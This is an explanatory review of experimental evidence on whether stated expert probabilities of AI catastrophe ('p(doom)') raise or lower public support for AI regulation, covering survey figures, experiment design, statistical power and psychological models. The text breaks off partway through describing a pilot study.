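# Does the stated probability of an AI catastrophe change support for AI regulation? The experimental evidence

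## The claim, the numbers in circulation and how experiments test it

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) often state a probability that it will cause human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent disaster. This probability is usually called p(doom). Published values range from well under 1% to near certainty, and by 2026 news outlets routinely reported them. Some people worry that readers who learn that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or 5% will become less concerned and less inclined to support licensing, mandatory testing, a pause in development or any other regulation. Such a fall in concern, policy support or action is a complacency effect. Others worry about a fatalism effect, in which the probability is so high that readers conclude nothing can help and stop supporting measures that might.

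Some campaigners for a halt to AI development already act on the complacency claim by leading with their highest estimates, because in their experience listeners shrug at "only 10%". A milder version of the claim appears in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its surveys of AI researchers: if nobody who works in AI worried about existential risk, "it would be a strong reason for the public to be reassured". That remark is about what people would have reason to feel. It takes an experiment to find out whether they do feel reassured, and whether that feeling changes what they want governments to do.

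Critics of putting a probability on AI catastrophe tend to assume that the numbers influence people. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not base costly rules on such estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like 10% "adds a sense of authority to an otherwise wild claim". Both objections are somewhat less urgent if the numbers don't change opinion.

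### The figures the public meets

The best-known figure, 5%, comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. Each researcher received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports medians of 5% for that outcome from future AI advances, 5% for the same outcome within 100 years, and 10% where the question named a failure to control advanced AI as the cause. The means were much higher, at 16.2%, 14.4% and 19.4%, because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. A journalist can therefore accurately report either "5%" or "16%" from the same set of answers.

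Lower numbers come from a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants: experts in fields that bear on existential risk, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert at 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, superforecasters gave about 2% and domain experts about 12%.

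Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a newer panel a similar question about the lesser catastrophe. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if progress is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. For 2030, the same experts gave 0.08% and 1%. Headlines based on this one survey could therefore cite a figure as low as 0.08% or as high as 10%.

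Estimates are higher again when catastrophe is defined more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, a survey in rounds that lets participants revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave each of 18 AI risks, out of 24 listed, at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction.

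Most people probably encounter p(doom) through individuals' estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Headlines such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) brought the figure to a general audience. The same month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, a number he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), published by Axios on 9 September, collected older estimates: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It also included 10–20%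 from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, dated August 2026, and the view of Yann LeCun, another pioneer, that AI doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A month later, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) listed about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no time horizon, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes.

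Figures also change when people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but a few lines after quoting him, Shendruk paraphrases this as "by 2030". Some low figures in circulation are shares of people rather than probabilities. In October 2025 Karanam reported, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that only about 3% of researchers in a University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. A researcher could put the probability of extinction at 20% and still worry more about misinformation, but a hurried reader may well mistake the 3% for a reassuring p(doom).

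Experimenters who show people a low probability of AI catastrophe have to choose the event, the deadline, the source and the summary statistic. A result for "a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, according to superforecasters" may not hold for "a 5% chance, according to AI researchers".

### From the figure to action

Researchers can separately measure each step between reading a number and acting on it. The number may change a reader's belief about how likely a catastrophe is. That belief may change how worried she feels, and the worry may change her policy support, meaning how far she favours a named measure. Another step is salience, meaning how important she considers AI compared with other issues such as prices or health care. The last step is action, such as signing a petition, giving money, writing to a legislator or basing her vote on the issue.

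A change at one step may not lead to a change at the next. A person can accept that the risk is 1% and stay as worried as before, because a 1% chance of everyone dying is still terrible. Or they can worry less about extinction but still support mandatory testing because of fraud or job losses. The steps also need not happen in order, since a frightening headline may raise worry without changing anyone's estimate of the odds.

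*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research finding that the public broadly favours strong regulation of AI but ranks the issue low against others. If a low stated probability of catastrophe makes people complacent by making AI seem less urgent, a survey that measures only support for a policy such as licensing will miss the effect. That effect could still matter, because politicians may respond more to public urgency than to a mild preference.

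Effects also tend to shrink between the stated probability, people's own estimates and their support for policy. Suppose that seeing a low figure lowers people's estimates by 10 points on average, and that a 10-point fall makes a person 3 points less likely to support licensing. A small survey would easily detect the change in belief, but only a very large one would detect the change in support. A study can therefore show clearly that a figure changes belief while leaving its effect on support for regulation very uncertain.

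### How an information experiment works

The main tool is the information experiment, a survey in which researchers show a fact, figure or message to randomly chosen respondents and compare their answers with those of respondents who did not see it. Researchers usually begin by asking respondents what they think the probability is, which is called their prior belief. The prior matters because an expert estimate of 5% is good news to someone who had guessed 40% but alarming to someone who had guessed one in a million. If a sample contains both kinds of people, their reactions can cancel out in the average, and researchers can separate them only if they asked for the prior first.

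Next, a computer randomly assigns each respondent to one of the experiment's groups, called arms. Random assignment makes the arms alike, on average, in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, measured or not. If the arms later differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what respondents saw.

Two surveys show the problems that arise without this step. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This correlation could arise because learning about the subject creates concern or because concerned people go and read about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closer to an experiment, since members of a Harvard audience gave their estimates before and after the same event. But their median estimate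 beforehand was already between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes this gap partly to self-selection. Comparing attendees' answers before and after the event also cannot show how much those answers would have changed if people had just been asked the question twice.

The control arm supplies that comparison. Its members see nothing, or a neutral text of similar length, and answer the same questions. Testing the complacency claim requires this arm. Suppose 60% of people who saw "1%" support licensing, against 66% of people who saw "30%". The low figure may have reduced support, or the high figure may have raised it. If support in the control arm is also 60%, the low figure had no effect and the high one added 6 points. An experiment with only a low arm and a high arm cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experiment with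 many arms, say 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90%, can trace the dose-response, which is how the outcome changes as the number rises, and would show whether support falls near the top, as the fatalism claim predicts.

After showing the figure, the researcher asks respondents to recall it, since a number that nobody noticed cannot have had an effect, and asks again for their own estimate. A change in that estimate is weaker evidence of a changed mind than it looks. People's answers tend to be pulled toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring, so someone may write "5%" merely because it is fresh in memory. If the researcher drops everyone who fails the recall check, the low arm keeps only its attentive members while the control arm keeps everybody, and the two groups are no longer alike. It is safer to keep all respondents in the arms to which they were randomly assigned.

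The experiment ends with questions on worry, policy and salience and, in the better studies, a measure of some real action. A good design then returns to the same people weeks later, because opinions that shift for only ten minutes matter little to legislation. By then the anchor has faded, along with much of the respondents' sense of what the study was about. But follow-ups suffer from attrition, and if more people drop out of one arm than another, random assignment no longer fully ensures that the groups are comparable.

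### Ceiling and demand effects

Two distortions, ceiling effects and complacency effects, recur in research on AI opinion. A ceiling effect occurs when a measure can't rise much further because nearly everyone already agrees. In a June 2026 poll for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 86% of American respondents supported a guaranteed off switch for AI, so a warning could add at most 14 points. A complacency effect is a fall in support. The measure has plenty of room to fall, but a yes/no question can still hide the change, because people who strongly favoured the off switch may come to favour it only mildly and still answer "yes". A scale running from strong opposition to strong support would catch some of that change.

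A demand effect arises when respondents give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read that experts see a 1% risk, and is then asked "how worried are you about AI?", can guess the expected reply. This biases the results towards complacency, so a small drop in worry straight after a low figure is more suspect than no change. Researchers can hide the survey's purpose among other topics, wait before asking the main questions, or measure actions that require money or effort from the respondent. They can also tell an extra group which answer they expect. If this barely changes the replies, subtler hints probably did not create the main result.

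### How small an effect a study can detect

Chance alone makes two arms differ a little, even when they saw the same thing. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually find, and it follows from a short formula for the number of people needed in each arm:

n per arm = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference the researcher wants to be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how much they vary. The value of z₁ sets the rate of false positives. At the customary 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, so a stated probability with no effect would produce a "significant" difference in one study out of twenty. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of size δ. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

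For a yes/no question, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share saying yes. If a question on licensing splits the public about evenly, σ² is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Detecting a 3-point fall in support (δ = 0.03) then takes 2 × 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 4,360 people per arm. Detecting a 5-point fall takes about 1,570 per arm. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

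| People per arm | Smallest difference usually found, yes/no question near 50% | The same in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.5 points | 0.25 |
| 500 | 8.9 points | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 0.13 |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 0.10 |
| 4,360 | 3 points | 0.06 |

The last column is for outcomes measured on a scale, such as worry from 1 to 7, where percentage points have no meaning. Researchers can reduce the required sample by asking the policy question both before and after showing the figure, because the first answer accounts for much of the variation in the second. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. But showing that a figure affects Democrats and Republicans differently takes about four times as many people as showing an overall effect of the same size.

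Suppose a study with 250 people per arm finds support 2 points lower among those who saw a low probability, and reports the difference as "not significant". The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of nearly 11 points to a rise of nearly 7. The study therefore cannot rule out a fall of 8 points, which would matter politically. "Not significant" means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one.

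Small studies can also overstate effects. With 250 people per arm, a difference must be almost 9 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 3 points, every significant result from a study of that size will overstate it about threefold or more. Journals and newspapers are also more likely to report those results than null ones.

To show that a figure has no meaningful effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She first chooses a margin, say 3 points, below which an effect would not matter. She then tests whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise larger than 3 points. If they do, she can say that any effect is smaller than the margin. In practice, she checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −3 and +3. With 5,000 people per arm and an observed fall of half a point, the interval runs from about −2.1 to +1.1, so the result passes. To have an 80% chance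 of passing when the true effect is zero, a study needs about 4,760 people per arm for a 3-point margin, or about 1,710 for a 5-point one.

No formula sets the margin. A 3-point fall could defeat a ballot measure that polls at 51% but would matter little for an off-switch proposal that polls at 86%. The researcher has to choose and defend the margin before seeing the results, because almost any study could pass if the researcher could choose a wide enough margin afterwards.

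## Why a low probability could lower support, raise it or leave it unchanged

Even a large experiment is hard to interpret without some idea of how a low probability should affect support. Psychologists and economists have several explanations of how people react to a stated probability, and these differ on both the direction and the size of the effect. More than one may be right, since people may react differently.

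### Where the reader starts

The simplest explanation is that a reader moves part of the way from her own estimate towards the experts':

new belief = (1 − w) × prior belief + w × figure shown

The weight w represents how much a person trusts the source, from 0 (she ignores the figure) to 1 (she adopts it). Suppose w is 0.5 and the figure is 5%, which researchers have also tried on the public. A person who initially estimated 15% would lower her estimate to 10%, while one who initially estimated 1% would raise hers to 3%.

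The change in belief is therefore w × (figure − prior). If everyone has the same w, the average change for a given figure depends only on the average prior. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a mean estimate of 50.5% before the event, so with w = 0.5, a figure of 5% would lower the mean by about 23 points. The same figure would leave the mean unchanged in a group whose average prior was 5%.

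The average belief can also fall when most people's belief rises. In a group of ten, for example, six people might initially put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and four at 47%. If, after seeing a figure of 5%, the six each rise by 1.5 points and the four each fall by 21, the group's average falls by 7.5 points.

Economists have estimated w for more familiar questions. Roth and Wohlfart (2020), in *How Do Expectations about the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?*, gave Americans different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. Respondents put a weight of about 0.32 on the forecast at first and about 0.13 two weeks later.

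People often discuss recessions, but many have probably never put a number on human extinction. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, separated people who could recall an expectation they had formed earlier from those who had to invent one during the survey. Those who invented one updated more strongly, but the change was less persistent, and their stated expectations had less bearing on their decisions. If the same holds for AI, a p(doom) figure could produce a large immediate change in stated beliefs but very little change in support for licensing.

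The value of w may also vary widely between people. In *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025) showed American and German households inflation forecasts that seemed more or less precise. Forecasts that seemed more precise had a larger effect, mostly because more people updated at all, and much less because each person moved further. An average w of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the respondents adopt the figure and half ignore it. Since published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differ so widely, many readers may decide that nobody knows and keep their own estimate.

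People may also give more weight to bad news. In an experiment by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, subjects received a high estimate of a risk from one party and a low estimate from another. They treated the high estimate as more informative whether it came from industry or from government. If w is 0.3 for a figure below the reader's prior and 0.7 for one above it, seeing 5% lowers the first person's estimate only from 15% to 12% and raises the second person's from 1% to 3.8%. In a sample split evenly between such people, the average estimate falls only from 8% to 7.9%.

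### From belief to policy

There are at least three views of how support for regulation depends on belief. On the conventional view of rational choice, people's willingness to pay for a small reduction in risk should be nearly proportional to the size of the reduction. By analogy, a 50% chance of catastrophe would justify fifty times as much effort as a 1% chance. Support for a law cannot rise fiftyfold, but it could rise linearly with belief. If each 10-point rise in belief adds 3 points of support for licensing, as assumed earlier, someone who puts the risk at 1% is 0.3 points more likely to support licensing than someone who puts it at zero. The difference is 3 points for someone who puts the risk at 10% and 15 points for someone who puts it at 50%. The reader whose estimate fell from 15% to 10% becomes 1.5 points less likely to support licensing. An experiment would need about 17,400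 people per arm to detect a fall that small.

People may also sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and want action only on the unsafe ones. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reviews the evidence for such thresholds and reports that people offered insurance against unlikely losses tend to pay little or nothing when the probability is below some level, and far more than the expected loss when it is above that level. In another study, researchers told participants that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% of participants said they would not wear a seat belt.

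The effect of a low p(doom) then depends on where the threshold lies. A person who tolerates any risk under 5% will want action at 10% and at 50% but not at 1%. If she starts at 9% and sees the superforecasters' 0.38%, with w = 0.5 she ends at about 4.7% and no longer supports action. A reader with the same threshold who falls from 15% to 10% still supports it. But the threshold for a disaster that kills everyone may be much lower than 5%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. People who judge AI by the standards of aviation will find 1% intolerable too, and only a figure very close to zero could reassure them.

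Probability neglect gives a similar result for a different reason. Sunstein argues that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people focus on how bad it is and give little weight to how likely it is. His clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), which asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment. The median answer was $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

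Sunstein found a weaker version of this when he asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. When the question just mentioned cancer, a tenfold higher risk raised the mean payment from about $71 to $194. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the mean rose from about $133 to $241. Both increases were much less than tenfold. The increase was proportionally smaller with the vivid description, as he had predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

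A related finding by Rottenstreich and Hsee did not replicate. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 70% when either prize was only a 1% chance and by 35% when it was certain, which suggested that emotion matters more when the odds are poor. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 47% choosing the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain. They did not repeat the shock experiment, but the failed replication is a reason for caution about small studies in this field.

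Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested whether people really ignore probabilities or only distort them. They had 82 students choose between pairs of medications with possible side effects, and between pairs of gambles with possible money losses that each student had rated as equally costly. For distorted probabilities they used a standard formula from prospect theory, a leading psychological model of risky choice:

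π(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here p is the stated probability and π(p) is the weight it carries in the decision. A low γ means that the person hardly distinguishes between middling probabilities, and a high δ raises the weight of all of them. The researchers modelled people who ignore probability with the minimax rule, under which a person chooses the option whose worst outcome is less bad. When students saw the side effects without prices attached, the minimax rule best described 31% of them, prospect theory best described 29%, and neither fitted the other 40%. For money losses, prospect theory fitted 95% and the minimax rule fitted nobody. So emotional outcomes led only some people to ignore probability.

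The average values of γ and δ from that experiment show roughly how much distortion matters. The table compares reactions to lower chances with the reaction to a 50% chance, which is set at 100.

| How belief affects the reaction | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Threshold at 5% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Threshold at 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distorted weighting, as for money losses | 24 | 58 | 100 |
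| Distorted weighting, as for side effects | 64 | 86 | 100 |
| Complete neglect | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If people feel about AI catastrophe as the students felt about side effects, replacing a 10% figure with a 1% figure would reduce their reaction by about a quarter, even if they fully believed the lower figure. It is uncertain whether they do feel that way. Extinction is as bad as an outcome can be, but it is abstract, and many people may have no vivid picture of how AI would cause it. Sunstein notes that probability neglect can also lead people to treat a real risk as if it did not exist. Someone who has never pictured an AI catastrophe might treat a 10% risk that way as well as a 1% risk.

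### When only the stated number moves

Anchoring complicates any test of these ideas, because it can change the estimate a person writes down without changing her attitude. Psychologists agree that it happens but disagree about why. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes two leading theories. According to "effortful adjustment", people start from the number they saw and move away from it until they reach a value they find plausible. Someone who starts from 0.38% therefore stops near the bottom of the range she finds believable. According to "scale distortion", the anchor changes how large other numbers feel. After seeing 0.38%, a person who would have written 10% finds that number huge and writes 3% instead, though she is as frightened as before.

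If the scale distortion theory is correct, an experiment could greatly lower stated p(doom) without changing worry or policy support, or making anyone complacent. *Anchoring without scale distortion* disputes the theory. It reports an experiment in which anchors still affected estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale, which the theory cannot easily explain. The result also suggests that researchers can't rely on a few filler questions to remove an anchor.

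Merely seeing a number probably has little effect on people's estimates. Klein and colleagues asked 6,826 people to predict the regional share of sales for a phone called either the P17 or the P97, and the name made almost no difference. But an expert's p(doom) is a direct answer to the question respondents are then asked, so it is much more likely to act as an anchor.

Anchoring and persuasion both move a respondent's answer part of the way towards the stated figure, so an estimate of w made minutes after the figure appears mixes the two effects. Researchers can separate them by adding an arm that asks whether the risk is above or below 5% and explains that a computer picked the number at random. If the random 5% shifts estimates as far as the experts' 5%, trust in experts contributed little to the shift. Researchers can also ask respondents to rank AI against nuclear war and pandemics,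 since a ranking contains no percentage for the anchor to shift.

### The figure as an alarm

The size of the number may matter less than the fact that experts give one at all. Someone who assumed that AI companies regard extinction as science fiction would learn something important if one of their senior researchers put the chance at 1%, and would learn much the same from 10%.

Axios describes a reaction of this kind in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger backed him and gave his estimate of over 10%. According to Axios, people inside the companies can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers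 before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

This explanation implies that even a low figure can raise support, especially if it comes from someone who builds the technology and has a commercial reason to deny the danger. Sunstein cites older studies consistent with this, in which discussing an unlikely risk increased people's concern even when most of the discussion consisted of trustworthy assurances that harm was extremely improbable. One likely reason is that discussion makes the harm easier to picture.

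Alarm may not lead to political demands, however. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings since the launch of ChatGPT increased public interest in regulating AI. A warning also has less effect on people who have already heard it. Respondents who saw the September headlines, including those in the control arm, bring that knowledge to any later survey. An experiment run now could therefore find almost no effect from a 1% figure even if the original news alarmed many people.

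### Very high figures

Fatalism depends on whether people think regulation would work. Suppose a reader values a law by how much it would reduce the probability of catastrophe. If she thinks it would remove a fifth of the risk whatever the risk is, it would cut a 10% risk by 2 percentage points and a 90% risk by 18, so a higher figure always strengthens the case. But she may take a very high figure to mean that the problem is nearly unsolvable. If she thinks a law could remove a share 1 − p of a risk p, the reduction is p × (1 − p). That is about 1 point at 1%, 9 at 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 1 at 99%, so she would value the law no more at 99% than at 1%.

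The wording of an estimate should therefore matter as much as the number. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves almost no chance of preventing a catastrophe. Marcus Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so a reader could take it as an argument for both. Most of the experimental evidence on fatalism comes from studies of dangers other than AI.

A reader may also disbelieve an extreme figure, in which case w in the updating formula shrinks as the figure gets further from her prior. If her prior is 10% and she gives a 50% estimate a weight of 0.5, she rises to 30%. If she gives a 99% estimate a weight of 0.05, she rises to about 14%, so the more frightening figure has less effect. Suspicion of motives could reduce w further, and Axios reports that many people dismissed Hubinger's post as a gaffe or as marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Disbelief can also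 weaken very low figures, since someone who thinks the chance is 50% may not take 0.38% seriously.

Support for regulation can fall at the highest stated probabilities either because respondents become fatalistic or because they don't believe the figure. Fatalists accept the figure but no longer think the law would help, so their support can fall below the control group's. Disbelievers roughly keep their earlier estimate and opinion. Researchers can't tell the two apart from policy questions alone, but they can if they also ask respondents afterwards for their own estimates and whether they think the law would help.

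### Predicted dose-response shapes

| Explanation | Policy support as the figure rises from under 1% to near 100% | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Updating with a linear link | A straight line, below the control arm for figures under the average prior and above it for higher ones | People with high and low priors react to the same figure in the same direction |
| Threshold | Flat, then a steep rise where many people cross their threshold, then flat again | Support climbs steadily across the whole range |
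| Probability neglect | Nearly flat from 1% upwards | A 50% figure raises support far more than a 1% figure |
| Anchoring alone | Flat, although people's stated estimates climb | Support moves with the estimates and stays moved weeks later |
| Alarm | A jump above the control arm at the lowest figure, then flat | A 1% estimate from an AI developer has no effect on people who had not heard such warnings |
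| Fatalism | A rise, then a fall that may go below the control arm | People who accept a 90% figure support regulation as much as those who accept 50% |
| Disbelief | A rise, then a return towards the control arm | People adopt a 99% figure as readily as a 50% one |

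## Experiments that show people an expert probability of AI catastrophe

No published experiment appears to have shown randomly chosen people different probabilities of AI catastrophe and then asked what they want governments to do about AI. Two small studies come closest. AI Impacts showed some respondents a 5% figure and recorded how their own estimates changed, but did not ask about worry or policy. Noah Wilson, who campaigns for more public outreach on AI risk, asked people about worry and policy after they had read a text that mentions 5%. But he had no control group, and the text included a lot of other alarming material.

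### The AI Impacts experiment

Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts compiled ten arguments that AI is an existential risk, and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, published in September 2024, describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts recruited them through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, and apparently required only that they be in America. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll" and warns that she and Young did no careful analysis or error checking.

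Respondents first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose a range such as 5–25%. Each person then read one of eleven texts, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. They answered no questions about worry, regulation or any other policy, so the experiment can't show whether a change in someone's estimate affects their worry or their support for a policy.

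Ten of the texts presented the arguments, and the eleventh was a control. The control had the same introduction as the others, to an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the argument that followed was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

The expert-opinion text named the people best placed to judge the risk, including AI researchers, forecasting experts and experts on AI risk. It then stated that the typical expert in each group often gives "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to the idea that AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment. That wording comes from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, and a commenter on the results quotes the same figure. Another version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* from August 2024, gives "0.4% to 5%" instead but also calls the probability substantial.

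Before reading anything, respondents gave a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. Those who used the buttons gave substantially lower numbers than the rest. Young suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

In the main round, 20% of the 500 respondents (about 100 people) raised their estimate after reading, 15% (about 75) lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap of 25 people or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so even the overall upward movement is uncertain.

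| Effect on estimates | Text | What it argued |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create futures that others find catastrophic |
| | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies |
| | Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle three | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will dominate humans in the same way |
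| | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals at odds with human welfare |
| | Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it decides better |
| Bottom five | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside |
| | Large impacts | Very large changes bring larger risks |
| | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone involved |
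| | Control (third from last) | AI may contribute substantially to music production |
| | Expert opinion (last) | Median experts often give the risk substantial credence, for example 5% |

The control text makes this ranking hard to trust. It gave no reason to fear extinction, yet it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and respondents rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts. They may have found it a good argument about music. Average ratings for all eleven texts fell between 2 and 3, and ratings often didn't match the change in estimates. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Respondents who used sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

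The first round, in which Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument, gave a clearer result. Of 40 respondents, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them, a split that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. In rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Respondents were not randomly assigned to rounds, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomized arms. Still, it suggests that counterarguments can lower stated probabilities even when people read them alongside arguments for AI risk.

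### Why the 5% figure came last

Grace found it interesting that expert opinion came last, because people constantly cite experts in public to justify concern about extinction. A commenter on the post, who describes the result as a "downward shift", suggested that people first state a probability higher than they really believe, then move it towards the experts' 5%. The commenter suspects the initial overstatement because the world would look quite different if the median person really expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction.

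If this explanation is right, the 5% figure may not have reassured anyone. A respondent who wrote 24% without much thought and later wrote 15% would be just as worried, and presumably just as supportive of regulation. The effect of the buttons fits this explanation, since a firm belief should not depend much on whether people type or click their answer. A 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, fits it too. The poll found that 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, while 72% worried little or not at all about AI in daily life.

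But that mismatch doesn't prove that people overstate their beliefs. A person can sincerely expect a 10% chance of disaster over several decades and rarely think about it, especially if she sees nothing she can do. A simpler explanation for the fall in estimates is that respondents trusted the experts, who tend to say 5%, while the average respondent started at 24%. If respondents gave the experts' estimate the same weight that Roth and Wohlfart's respondents at first gave to a recession forecast (0.32), their average would fall by about 6 points. This would be a real change in belief, and worry could fall with it.

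Anchoring could produce the same fall even if respondents didn't trust the experts. The wording of the questions may also have mattered, because the experts' 5% was for extinction or "similar" disempowerment, while respondents estimated the chance of extinction or "substantial" disempowerment, which could include much milder outcomes. A respondent could therefore accept the experts' figure and give a higher one without contradiction. Some people may also judge an argument by whether it makes catastrophe likely, rather than possible. One reader of AI Impacts' list of arguments answered the accompanying polls that way, often with a "no", and noted that a 5% risk "clearly isn't trying to argue that it's likely".

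Chance is the hardest explanation to dismiss. If the main round divided its respondents evenly, about 45 people read each text. Suppose all eleven texts had exactly the same effect, with 20% of readers moving up and 15% moving down. On average, a group would have about two more people moving up than down, but the lowest of the eleven groups would have about four more moving down than up. The expert opinion text would have a one in eleven chance of being the lowest. People also proposed reasons for the result only after seeing it, so a good fit between reason and result is weaker evidence.

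A group of 45 is also too small to detect a moderate effect. If individual changes in the estimate had a standard deviation of 12 points, which is only a guess, a comparison between the expert-opinion and control groups would usually detect a difference of about 7 points or more. The experiment could easily miss the 6-point fall expected from ordinary updating.

AI Impacts published the individual answers, so researchers could test some of these explanations without a new survey. Both updating and anchoring predict that readers of the expert-opinion text who started above 5% lowered their estimates and those who started below it raised theirs. Chance can produce the same pattern, since people who happen to give an unusually high or low first answer tend to give a more ordinary one the second time. Splitting readers of the music text the same way would show how much movement to expect by chance.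 But these data can't show whether a lower estimate made anyone less supportive of regulation.

### A pilot study that asked about regulation

Wilson randomly assigned 100 people in the United States to read one of four texts about AI risk, with 25 people per text. Twenty were his friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, an online research panel. After reading, they reported whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their support for federal regulation of the AI industry.

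One text, about expert opinion, reported that most respondents in a survey of 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or another catastrophic outcome from AI. It also reported that the philosopher Toby Ord considers AI the most likely cause of extinction, ahead of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It named well-known supporters of a six-month pause and gave forecasts of when AI would surpass people at every task. Readers therefore saw the 5% figure alongside many other reasons to worry.

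Wilson scored the answers from −1 for less concerned or supportive, through 0 for no change, to 3 for much more.

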